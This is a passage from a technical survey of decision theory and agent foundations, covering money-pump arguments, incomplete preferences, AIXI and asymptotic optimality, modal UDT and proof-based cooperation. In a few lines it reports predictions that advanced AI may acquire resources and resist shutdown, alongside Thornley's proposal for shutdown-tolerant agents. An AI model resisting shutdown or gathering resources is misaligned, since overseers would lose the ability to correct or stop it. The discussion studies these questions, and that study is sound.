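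Thoma objects that Hammond's two requirements rest on different views of what Frieda is trying to achieve. If she wants the best prospect still open to her at each moment, she has no reason to regret that she once preferred C. If she wants to do well by the prospects she faced at the start, she should gamble as planned, even though she would now rather have the certain million. She has no reason on either view to satisfy both requirements, so she can keep her preferences. Thoma finds it more damaging that Frieda might pay somebody to hold her to her plan, since this is a sure loss. But if Frieda values lotteries only for the outcomes they may bring, Thoma thinks she could carry out the plan without paying. An agent can therefore avoid the loss in at least two ways, by obeying the sure-thing principle or by making a plan and sticking to it.

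### Leaders and successors

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post from April 2026, tries to make its argument without appealing to monetary loss. Its author asks what is wrong with having cyclic preferences over three cities and paying to travel around them in circles. The theorem replaces the exploiter with a leader who must appoint a successor.

The post's theorem has two axioms. The first is that the agent is a *consequentialist*, which in the post means that its behaviour depends only on the ordered list of lotteries it faces, one for each action. This is a weak demand on what the agent wants, since an agent that always performs the first action on the list satisfies it. The second axiom, *reflective stability*, concerns a leader who chooses a successor before chance decides which situation the successor will face. If one candidate would bring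 about the same results as the leader in every situation, the leader's choice must lead to the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate. The theorem states that a consequentialist is reflectively stable in every possible setup of this kind if and only if it maximises expected utility.

An agent that always performs the first action fails in the following example. In situation 1, the first action gives an apple and the second gives bread. In situation 2, these outcomes are swapped, and in situation 3, both actions give an apple. The candidates are Ann, who is listed first, and Bob.

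| Possible situations (equally likely) | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Acts like the leader, so gets an apple or bread with equal probability | Gets an apple in both |
| 1 and 3 | Gets bread in situation 1 and an apple in situation 3 | Acts like the leader, so gets an apple in both |

In both rows, appointing Ann gives an even chance of an apple or bread, and appointing Bob gives an apple for certain. The leader therefore faces the same lotteries each time and must make the same choice. But stability requires appointing Ann in the first row and Bob in the second.

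The general proof uses the same trick. Suppose the agent turns down a shift in its lottery, such as from apples towards bread, in one situation and turns down the opposite shift in another. One can then build a pair of setups like those in the table, so a stable agent never does this. The shifts a stable agent turns down form a convex set, and a hyperplane separates them from their reverses, much as in the proof of Wald's theorem. The direction perpendicular to the hyperplane gives each outcome a number, its utility. If two lotteries tie, a second utility function decides between them, then a third if they still tie, and so on. The agent is therefore never indifferent between different lotteries, so one cannot rationalise arbitrary behaviour by assigning the agent a constant utility function. Because of these tie-breakers, the agent can violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

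The theorem depends heavily on the words "every possible setup." A commenter gave the example of someone who climbs a mountain because they like climbing. If the outcome includes the climb, then some setup must contain an action "climb" that is certain to result in not having climbed, which is impossible. If the outcome leaves out the climb, the climber cares about something besides outcomes and isn't a consequentialist. The author replied that one has to define actions and outcomes so that any action could in principle lead to any outcome, for instance by treating actions as signals to the muscles. The author also conceded that the theorem fails for anyone who insists on caring about the actions themselves.

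People don't often appoint successors either, as the post's author admits. The author hopes that something similar applies to thinking, since adopting a plan is a bit like choosing the agent who will act later. But thinking also involves computation, and a thinker isn't given a list of lotteries to choose from. The author leaves the version for real agents to be discovered.

### Incomplete preferences

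Much of the argument about AI has centred on completeness, partly because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build systems that don't resist being shut down. An agent with a *preferential gap* between the Fabergé egg and the lost wedding album still can't rank them when a dollar is added to the egg, whereas an indifferent agent would then prefer the egg.

Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A−, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A− but can't rank B against either. If it starts with A, it may trade A for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B. It may then trade B for A− for the same reason. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg and a dollar poorer.

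Thornley replies that the agent's preferences allow this loss but don't force it. The agent can avoid it by following the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it then refuses A−. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices, this rule never requires it to act against a preference. Suppose the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than an earlier option X, and the only alternative left, Z, is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so everything on this path was worse than X, and an agent with foresight wouldn't have taken it.

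The rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, so the agent is not a consequentialist in the sense of the 2026 theorem, which excludes such agents by assumption. It also does not maximise expected utility across separate problems. It may choose the album over the egg plus a dollar on Monday and the egg over the album plus a dollar on Tuesday, and no utility function over these outcomes is consistent with both choices.

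John Wentworth and David Lorell answered in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee and use themselves as the example. They are sharing a pizza, and their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

They swap pizzas only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they can't rank anchovy against either topping.

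Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. One of them vetoes each swap, so they keep what they have. This gives David an expected utility of 2 and John 1.5. If they sign a contract not to veto these swaps, David gets 2.5 and John gets 2. If the pepperoni offer is twice as likely as the anchovy offer, David gains nothing from this contract. They can fix this by having David's promise take effect with probability one half. They then eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni as often as they used to eat mushroom.

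Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If there is no such trio, a utility function describes the preferences. They conclude that avoiding dominated strategies does imply maximising utility, but they list several problems with the argument. The committee members might disagree about which offers are likely and so fail to agree on a contract. The members are also far-sighted when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade, although a designer or a training process could supply the foresight.

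Thornley responded that the problem comes from the veto rule. A committee that looks ahead can reject any plan if another available plan is better for some member and worse for none, and choose freely among the rest. Wentworth objected that real agents don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that agents can assign probabilities to future offers and compare the resulting lotteries.

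The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Wald's hyperplane argument yields weights for people as well as for worlds, so if the committee can randomise, any undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the equal-odds pizza example, the contract maximises the unweighted sum. An observer who saw only one plan could therefore describe the committee as a single utility maximiser. Thornley's agent can differ from a utility maximiser only when it plans for each problem separately, because the weights may then change from one problem to the next, as they did for the worst-case program.

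Thornley also admits that an agent with a preferential gap has no obvious reason to preserve it, because forming a preference for either option never leads to a choice that the agent now considers worse. Incomplete preferences might therefore disappear over time even if no money pump can exploit them.

### From "acts as if" to "contains"

According to Thornley, writers on AI safety often predict that advanced AI will look goal-directed, acquire resources and resist shutdown, on the grounds that it will be representable as maximising expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) is more cautious and claims only that there is some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent. Both claims are about behaviour, and it takes further argument to show that the system contains a utility function, because a lookup table could satisfy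 every axiom in this section.

Thoma notes that most decision theorists, especially economists, regard utility, and often probability too, as a construct for describing preferences. Realists take degrees of belief to be psychological states that help to cause choices, so Zynda's example is a problem for them. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott asks whether such rival representations describe different minds or are two notations for the same one. p and p² seem to be two notations, since anyone can convert one into the other. That answer is less convincing for the voter who is 75% sure and the one who thinks the race is even, because they place the same bets but would give different answers if asked who would win.

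Evidence other than the choices themselves could justify the step. One would look for a quantity in the system that changes with evidence as a probability should and affects many different decisions. Artificially changing that quantity should change those decisions as the formula predicts. Alternatively, a theorem could add a premise about the program, such as a limit on its size.

Language models show that an agent can choose consistently without having usable beliefs. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods. On an index where 1 normally means that some utility function explains all the choices, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, better than people in comparable experiments. Results for later models are mixed. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfy the expected utility axioms, while Ajayi and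 colleagues (2026) still found considerable incoherence. Yamin and colleagues (2026) tested beliefs more directly by asking models for probabilities in decision tasks, and found that these did not fully explain the models' subsequent choices.

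## Agents meant to do well in every computable environment

The door game had only two environments. The class of all environments that a computer program could simulate, using random numbers if necessary, is at the other extreme. It contains chess, Go, and countless arbitrary games whose rules change on the thousandth move. If doing well across a class forces some structure on an agent, one might expect the largest class to force the most structure.

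### AIXI

Marcus Hutter defined the best-known agent for this class, AIXI, in 2000. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, later rewards count for less, and V(π, ν) is now this discounted total, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 as well. AIXI is the policy π that maximises

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν,

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's prior weight. To choose an action, AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule, finds the best plan for the resulting mixture of environments and takes the first step of that plan. Then it starts again with the new observation.

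No computer can run AIXI, because K is uncomputable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI is optimal only on average under this prior, so other agents can do better in particular environments. AIXI has a prior, a world model and a planner by definition, which doesn't show that an agent needs them to score well.

A lookup table can score almost as well as AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that discounting makes rewards after some step k negligible. A program can therefore store AIXI's actions for the first k steps, then repeat a single action forever, and with a large enough k it comes as close to AIXI's average score as you like. Writing the table requires knowing AIXI's actions, but the finished program does no inference or planning.

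### Every policy is undominated

Hutter's short proof shows that AIXI is undominated. Leike and Hutter proved that in this class every other policy is undominated too.

If a rival policy does better than π in some environment, the two must act differently after some history that both can reach. Another environment can replay that history's observations and rewards, then give reward 1 forever if the next action is π's and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in this second environment, so it doesn't dominate π. The second environment is computable even if π isn't, because it only has to store one finite history and one action.

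The extra environment that protected "always left" in the door game worked much the same way. Such environments are simple, so the problem also arises in much smaller classes than this one.

### Bad priors

The average in AIXI's definition ranks policies, but the ranking depends on the prior, which depends on the programming language used to measure K. If the task is only to predict a computable sequence, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed that no such bound holds for AIXI.

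Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* can be built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It puts, say, ten times the weight of AIXI's usual mixture on an environment that behaves like that mixture while the agent follows the policy, but yields zero reward forever after the first departure. An agent with this prior believes that any departure has a 10 in 11 chance of ending all reward, so a departure is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If it expects more than 0.1 from doing nothing, it does nothing. It can't correct its belief about departures, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations until it departs. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI would predict only a third of the bits in a binary sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing.

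If an agent's lifetime is finite, then for any policy there is a prior that gives every computable environment positive weight and makes that policy uniquely optimal on the histories it can produce. So we can describe even the mechanical arm bolted to the left door as a Bayesian with such a prior. Because a description of this kind fits every policy, it gives us no information about the agent.

Leike and Hutter call these priors unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One might require that programs can be translated between the chosen language and an ordinary one with few extra bits. In the example above, a program from the ordinary language needs only four extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. The reverse translation has to include a description of the favoured policy, which is short if the policy is to do nothing.

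Weighting all environments equally can make every policy do equally well on average. Suppose that in the ten-day door game every assignment of prizes to histories is equally likely. Then whatever has happened so far, each door hides a prize with probability one half, and every policy averages five prizes. Results of this kind are called *no free lunch* theorems. Leike and Hutter construct a similar case, a universal prior under which all policies tie because it averages over all ways of relabelling the agent's actions during a finite lifetime. One policy can be better than another on average only because the prior gives some environments more weight, so the class alone can't single out a kind of agent.

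### Optimality in the long run

Long-run standards of optimality don't need a prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare an agent's expected future reward with the most that any agent could expect from the same point on. *Strong asymptotic optimality* requires this shortfall to approach zero in every environment of the class. *Weak asymptotic optimality* requires only that its average over time approach zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever if the share of time they take up approaches zero.

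AIXI meets neither standard. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is even weakly optimal in all computable environments, because these agents eventually stop exploring. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that they learn the value only of what they do.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a numerical example in which an agent chooses between two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of ½. Button B gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. The agent assigns probability ½ to "forever" and spreads the rest over the possible starting steps, with most of it on early ones. Reward at each step counts 0.9 times as much as reward at the step before.

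At the start, pressing B once and then returning to A if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always pressing A, so the agent explores. But suppose it presses B at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that B will ever give a reward is now 1 in 103, and another press is worth less than 0.46, so the agent correctly concludes that it should press A from then on. If B starts giving rewards later, the agent gets half the reward it could have had and never finds out.

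Other agents can do better, but Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments when the discount function is computable. Suppose pressing A gives a reward of ½ and pressing B gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of B presses. Now suppose a second environment is identical up to that point, but afterward a long enough run of B presses unlocks a reward of 1 for each further press. The agent never makes such a run, so it sees the same rewards as in the first environment and keeps getting ½ when at least ¾ is available.

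They also showed that no deterministic program is even weakly optimal, because an environment can run a copy of the program and reward every action except the one the program chooses. Long-run optimality therefore rules out every deterministic program, including the lookup tables that the average did not rule out. For some discount functions that make the agent's planning horizon grow in proportion to its age, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, whether or not it is computable.

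With ordinary geometric discounting, as in the button example, Lattimore and Hutter did find a weakly optimal agent for deterministic computable environments. It goes down a list of all these environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its observations. At each step k, it also has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log k steps. These bursts become rarer but never stop occurring, so eventually one exposes any mistake that matters in the agent's model.

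Random exploration is enough to meet the strong standard as well. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes Inq, a Bayesian agent that goes on "expeditions" of various lengths to gather information. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take it. The information it can gain is finite, so the probability of exploring falls to zero, and by then Inq predicts the results of all courses of action well. The guarantee covers all computable environments, including random ones, as long as the agent doesn't become more and more far-sighted.

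### Optimism and sampling

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes agents that don't schedule any exploration. Such an agent picks, from all the environments that fit its observations, the one in which it could get the most reward. It follows the best policy for that environment until an observation contradicts the choice, then picks again.

In a finite class of deterministic environments, this agent is exactly optimal from some step on. It can discard only finitely many environments, so it eventually keeps one for good, though this may not be the true one. From then on, its reward matches what that environment predicts, which is at least as much as the best policy could get in the true environment. Sunehag and Hutter's bound implies that, with a discount of 0.9, the agent falls short of optimal by more than one per cent of the maximum on at most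 about 46 steps per environment in the class.

Suppose button B starts giving reward at some step from 0 to 1,000, or never. The optimistic agent presses B at every step until it gets a reward, and gives up only after 1,001 failures. If there were no last possible starting step, an environment in which B gives reward from the current step on would always fit the agent's observations, so it could press B forever without reward. The guarantee therefore does not extend to the class of all computable environments, but it does extend to finite classes of stochastic environments if the agent discards those that fit its observations much worse than the best one does. The agent then eventually performs within any chosen margin of the optimum, with a probability that the designer can set as close to one as desired.

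William Thompson proposed *Thompson sampling* in 1933 for simple choice problems. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment over its planning horizon, and then draws again. In the button example, it always has some chance of drawing an environment in which B has begun to pay, so it always returns to B eventually. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the agent's expected shortfall approaches zero in any countable class that contains the true environment. The class of computable environments is countable, so the result holds whenever the true environment is computable. This property, called optimality *in mean*, neither implies weak optimality nor follows from it. The paper also gives an example in which Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal.

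An agent that does well by this standard can do badly on average. Leike and colleagues imagine 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 pulls, a Bayesian agent that stays with the first lever collects 1 less in total than the best possible. Thompson sampling collects about 50 less, because it tries one lever after another until it finds the best one.

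### Doing without a world model

All of these agents use explicit models of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents the first universal agent that has a long-run guarantee without using such a model. The agent, AIQI, has a prior over *return-predictors*, which take the history and a possible action and give probabilities for the total reward over a fixed number of future steps. It doesn't predict observations or simulate futures. AIQI updates the prior as rewards come in and usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally acts at random.

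The predictions converge on the true value of each action, given how AIQI itself will behave afterwards, and AIQI nearly always takes the best action by this measure. With discounting, a policy is close to optimal if no single change of action at any point would improve it much. Kim and Lee show that AIQI is strongly asymptotically optimal to within any margin ε, provided it acts at random rarely enough. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, their theorem allows one random step in a thousand.

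The theorem assumes a *grain of truth*, meaning that AIQI's predictors include the correct one. This premise is hard to satisfy because which predictor is correct depends on AIQI's behaviour, which in turn depends on the predictors. The known way to satisfy it uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that consult the same device. Neither AIQI nor any of its rivals for the class of all computable environments is a practical program.

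| Agent | How it chooses | Environments | Long-run guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Best action for the first model that fits, with random bursts | All computable, deterministic | Weak |
| Inq | Best action on average over all models, with expeditions | All computable | Strong |
| Optimistic agent | Best action for the most favourable model that fits | Finite class, deterministic | Exactly optimal from some step on |
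| Thompson sampling | Best action for a model drawn at random | Any countable class | In mean |
| AIQI | Highest predicted return, with random actions | Any class that satisfies the grain of truth | Strong, to within ε |

AIQI satisfies nearly the same standard as Inq, but without Inq's world model or planning. So long-run optimality, even in its strong form, doesn't require an explicit world model. It might still be possible to work out facts about the environment from AIQI's predictions, but that would be a recovery result.

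AIQI and AIXI also differ when they start from a history produced by another agent's actions. AIQI then learns how good each action is when followed by behavior like that agent's, and Kim and Lee prove that it can therefore remain well short of the optimum. Hutter had shown that AIXI succeeds from such a history whenever some policy can.

### Irreversible mistakes

The long-run standards compare an agent's performance with the best possible from its present position. An agent that has entered a trap therefore counts as optimal, because its actions there no longer affect how well it does.

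Cohen and colleagues (2020) assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. They show that, for any given event, a strongly optimal agent will then with probability one either make it happen or lose the ability to make it happen. One such event is the agent's own destruction. Suppose the agent tried some dangerous course of action only finitely often. There would then be a computable environment, identical so far, in which one more try brings maximal reward forever. The agent has to be optimal in that environment too, so it keeps trying. If every try carries at least some fixed risk of destruction, the agent will eventually be destroyed.

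AIXI may decide at some point that settling a question isn't worth the risk, and the paper calls this reasonable. One of its authors remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. A system that people rely on in a dangerous world should not be asymptotically optimal over every computable environment, so theorems about agents with that property may not apply to it.

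Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest goal of eventually doing at least as well as a mentor, such as a person. Their agent, Mentee, achieves this while leaving exploration to the mentor. It has explicit beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy, but a program that just copied the mentor would achieve the same goal.

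## Agents that search for proofs: optimality results in provability logic

The agents discussed so far had to discover which environment they were in. In another group of theorems, the agent has the full source code of its environment and only has to work out what the code implies, which is hard if the code refers to the agent itself.

Newcomb's problem is the standard example. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a second box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. We can write this as a program that runs the agent once to decide whether to fill the box, then runs it again to see what it takes. To find its best action, the agent can try to prove statements about this program, such as "if I take one box, I get $1 million". It can't run the program instead, because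 the program would run the agent, which would run the program, and so on forever.

### Proofs about proofs

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode formulas, proofs and programs, so sentences of PA can describe what a program outputs or what PA proves. We write □A for "PA proves A" and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. So □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent. Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, it can't prove ¬□⊥.

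Everything PA proves about the numbers is true, so one might expect PA to prove □A → A ("if PA proves A, then A") for every sentence A. *Löb's theorem*, from the 1950s, rules this out: PA proves □A → A only when it also proves A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives a short proof:

1. Suppose PA proves □A → A. Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence B that is equivalent to "if PA proves B, then A".
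2. If PA proves B, it also proves that it proves B, because it can check the proof. Combining this with B itself, it proves A.
3. PA can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves □B → □A. With the assumption from step 1, it proves □B → A.
4. But □B → A is equivalent to B. So PA proves B, hence also □B, and hence A.

Löb's theorem can lead an agent that reasons about itself to make a worse choice. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the sentence S, "if I take the $10, I get nothing", and otherwise takes the $10. If PA proves S, the program takes the $5, which makes S true because its "if" part is false. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → S, where □S means "PA proves S". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, so the program takes the $5.

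Logicians study □ with a system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that the theorems of GL are exactly the general principles about □ that PA can prove, among those written with only □ and the ordinary connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if"). A computer can decide whether any given formula follows from GL, which is not true of PA.

We also need GL's *fixed point theorem*. Suppose we want a sentence p that is equivalent to a given formula containing p. If every p in the formula is inside a □, there is always a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. For example, the sentence "PA doesn't prove this sentence" is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Without the condition on □, there may be no solution, as when the formula is ¬p, or every sentence may be a solution, as when the formula is p itself.

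### Modal UDT

In 2014 Vladimir Slepnev proposed writing updateless decision theory (UDT) in provability logic. UDT chooses a policy, which maps each possible observation to an action, but for the theorems we can treat each policy as a single action. Suppose there are finitely many actions, and finitely many outcomes ranked from best to worst.

A *modal decision problem* has a formula for each outcome, giving the condition under which it occurs. The formula can refer to which action the agent takes. A *modal decision theory* has a formula for each action, giving the condition under which the agent takes it, and this formula can refer to outcomes only inside a □. In both cases, GL must prove that exactly one of the formulas is true. The □ is required because the environment can run the agent, but the agent can only prove things about the environment. By the fixed point theorem, every modal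 decision theory takes a definite action in every modal decision problem.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* works through a simple case. The environment gives a reward of 10 if the agent takes action 1, and a reward of 5 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if I take action 1, I get 10", and otherwise takes action 2. Let a stand for "the agent takes action 1". Getting 10 is equivalent to a, so the agent's rule becomes a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

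*Modal UDT* extends this rule to any number of actions and outcomes:

1. Start with the best outcome. Go through the actions in order, and take the first for which PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome occurs".
2. If there is no such action, do the same for the next best outcome, and so on down the list.
3. If no action provably leads to any outcome, take action 1.

An ordinary computer can't run this procedure, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. The procedure assumes a *halting oracle*, a hypothetical device that determines whether a search will ever succeed. Other versions search only for proofs up to some length.

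Modal UDT avoids the $5 mistake because it never rejects an action because of a proof that the action leads to something bad. It acts only on a proof that an action leads to the outcome it is currently looking for. Since PA proves only truths, taking that action produces the outcome. Modal UDT can still miss a better action if PA can't prove that the action is better.

### A fair problem that each theory fails

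A decision problem is *fair* if its outcome depends only on the action taken, not on the program that chose it. Newcomb's problem as programmed above is fair, since any agent that takes one box gets a million. A problem is *provably fair* if GL can prove that agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This is true whenever the problem refers to the agent's action only outside any □, meaning that it runs the agent instead of looking for proofs about it.

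Benja Fallenstein proved that every modal decision theory does worse than it could in some provably fair problem. The LessWrong user drnickbone had already given the argument in words. In the problem that defeats a theory T, the payoffs depend on what T would do in that same problem. An agent that does what T would do gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that does anything else gets the best.

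The problem can refer to T's action without circularity because T depends on the problem only through what PA can prove. The fixed point theorem therefore gives us a sentence for each action that is true exactly if T takes it. We put these sentences into the problem, which then only has to compare the agent's action with T's. The problem is fair because every agent that takes T's action gets the same outcome. T necessarily takes its own action, so it gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes some other action gets the best. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar environment, which runs a copy of a program and rewards every action except the one that program takes.

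Let T be modal UDT, with two actions and payoffs of 10 and 5. PA proves that this agent will get 5, because the agent is provably the one the problem was built to defeat. So if PA proved "if I take action 1, I get 10", it would also prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. But the agent would take action 1 on finding that proof, so PA would have proved something false. The same reasoning applies to action 2. Both searches for 10 therefore fail, and the agent takes action 1, which provably leads to 5, although action 2 would have given 10.

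### Adding a true axiom

Fallenstein's second result is that for every provably fair problem, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT is optimal if it searches for proofs using φ and the axioms of PA.

Since the problem is fair, each action leads to a definite outcome, whoever takes it. Let φ be the list of these facts, such as "action 1 leads to 5 and action 2 leads to 10", and let j be the best outcome that any action leads to. Given φ, the agent can prove that some particular action leads to j, so it stops searching when it gets to that action, if not before. It can't have stopped at an outcome better than j, because it would then have taken an action that it had proved would lead to that outcome. The proof used only true axioms, so the outcome would have occurred, but no action leads to anything better than j.

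The theorem is not very impressive in this form, because φ gives the agent the full table of payoffs. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a version with a weaker assumption. If modal UDT can prove which action a rival modal decision theory takes in a provably fair problem and which outcome the rival gets, then modal UDT does at least as well as the rival. Because the problem is provably fair, modal UDT can also prove that the rival's action would lead to the same outcome for itself. It therefore takes that action unless it first finds one at least as good.

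Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the axiom doesn't need to mention payoffs or rivals. It can just be a strong enough statement of PA's consistency. Write □ⁿ⊥ for ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, so that □²⊥ means "PA proves that PA is inconsistent". All these sentences are false, and their negations ¬□ⁿ⊥ get stronger as n increases. The result relies on the theorem that every sentence built only from ⊥, □ and the ordinary connectives is equivalent to some combination of the sentences □ⁿ⊥. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, counts this theorem among the oldest in provability logic, and Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* notes that one can compute fixed points in this form. If we add ¬□ⁿ⊥ for a large enough n, PA with this axiom can prove that every □ᵏ⊥ in the combination is false, which settles whether the whole sentence is true. The outcome of each action in a modal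 decision problem is a sentence of this kind, so the agent can now work it out.

For the problem built to defeat modal UDT, n = 2 is enough. To show that modal UDT takes action 1, we assumed that PA proves nothing false, which PA can't justify for itself. PA with the axiom ¬□²⊥ can prove that the original modal UDT takes action 1, so an agent that has this axiom can prove that action 2 yields 10, and takes it.

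The agent with ¬□²⊥ is also a modal decision theory, so another fair problem defeats it, and that problem requires a larger n. For every provably fair problem, some n is large enough, but no single n works for all of them.

### Does the losing agent decide badly?

One defense of modal UDT is that it loses these problems because it lacks information or computing power, not wisdom. The program that always takes action 2 gets 10 without any reasoning, but it would get 5 if the payoffs were swapped. According to the improved theorem, a rival can beat modal UDT in a provably fair problem only if modal UDT can't prove what the rival does or what payoff the rival gets. If modal UDT had these facts, it would do at least as well as the rival.

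This seems right as a comparison of decision methods, since a chess player who loses to an opponent with ten times as long to think may still have the better method. But giving the agent a different axiom for each problem lowers the standard of optimality, because we no longer ask one agent to do well in all of them.

The theorems show that modal UDT's procedure is sufficient for optimal action, given the right axiom, but not that it is necessary. For any single fair problem, a program that always takes the best action is also optimal, and it doesn't search for proofs. For a finite list of problems, a lookup table is enough.

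An agent can be optimal on the whole infinite class of provably fair modal problems without running modal UDT. The result of each action is a combination of sentences □ⁿ⊥, all of which are false. So an ordinary program, with no halting oracle, can reduce each result to such a combination, replace every □ⁿ⊥ with "false", compute which outcome each action leads to, and take the best action. It never has to prove anything about itself. Fallenstein's first theorem doesn't apply to this program, because no fixed set of modal formulas describes its choices in all problems. A problem outside the modal class could still defeat the program by running a copy of it. The program has to calculate the consequences of actions in some way, but its algorithm is quite different from modal UDT's. An argument that optimal agents must use something like UDT needs further assumptions, which a separate uniqueness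 theorem is meant to supply.

### When the environment predicts the agent

The optimality result covers environments that run the agent. It fails for some very simple environments that predict the agent by looking for proofs about it. Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and two outcomes, good and bad:

- In Universe 1, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes a.
- In Universe 2, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes b.

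Always taking a succeeds in Universe 1, and always taking b succeeds in Universe 2, but no modal decision theory succeeds in both. To see why, suppose PA is inconsistent. PA then proves everything, so every formula □φ within the theory's formulas is true, whatever φ is, and the theory takes the same action in both universes. PA can prove that this follows from its inconsistency.

Suppose a theory succeeds in both universes. Then PA proves that the theory takes a in Universe 1 and b in Universe 2. PA also proves that if PA is inconsistent, the theory takes the same action in both. So PA proves its own consistency. But PA is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove this, and therefore no such theory exists.

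An agent can even fail here while taking the right action. If modal UDT considers a before b, it takes a in Universe 1 and succeeds. Working out the fixed point shows that it takes b in Universe 2. But PA can't prove this, because PA can't prove its own consistency, and modal UDT would take a if PA were inconsistent, so the outcome is bad. These universes aren't fair, since they can give different outcomes to two agents that take the same action if PA can prove what only one of them does.

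A stronger predictor removes this obstacle. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. According to a comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, if both universes search for proofs in PA+100, a modal agent can succeed in both. The agent takes one action if its own proof search succeeds and the other if it fails, and PA+100 can prove which happens.

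However, the post also describes an environment where a strong predictor keeps the agent from getting the best payoff. Taking b always yields 5. Taking a yields 10, unless the predictor has proved that the agent takes b, in which case it yields 0. The agent is a version of modal UDT that adds another consistency axiom after each failed search, but the predictor's system is stronger than any the agent uses. To prove that taking a yields 10, the agent would have to prove that the predictor has not proved that the agent takes b. If the predictor's system were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one, and the agent can't prove that a system stronger than its own is consistent. So the agent takes b and gets 5, while a program that always takes a gets 10.

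### Cooperation between programs

Proof search has also produced results about agents that interact with each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once, after each has read the other's source code. Each program cooperates or defects. A program scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect.

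Earlier researchers had proposed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It can't be exploited, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it also defects against a program that differs from it only in a trivial detail of the code. *FairBot* is more flexible because it cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.

When one FairBot plays another, each searches for a proof that the other cooperates, and Slepnev had shown that both searches succeed. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second one does. By their definitions, □A → B and □B → A. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately, so both programs cooperate. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B". The two programs don't need to have the same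 code, and Barasz and colleagues show that they don't need to use the same axioms either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same derivation in showing that a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

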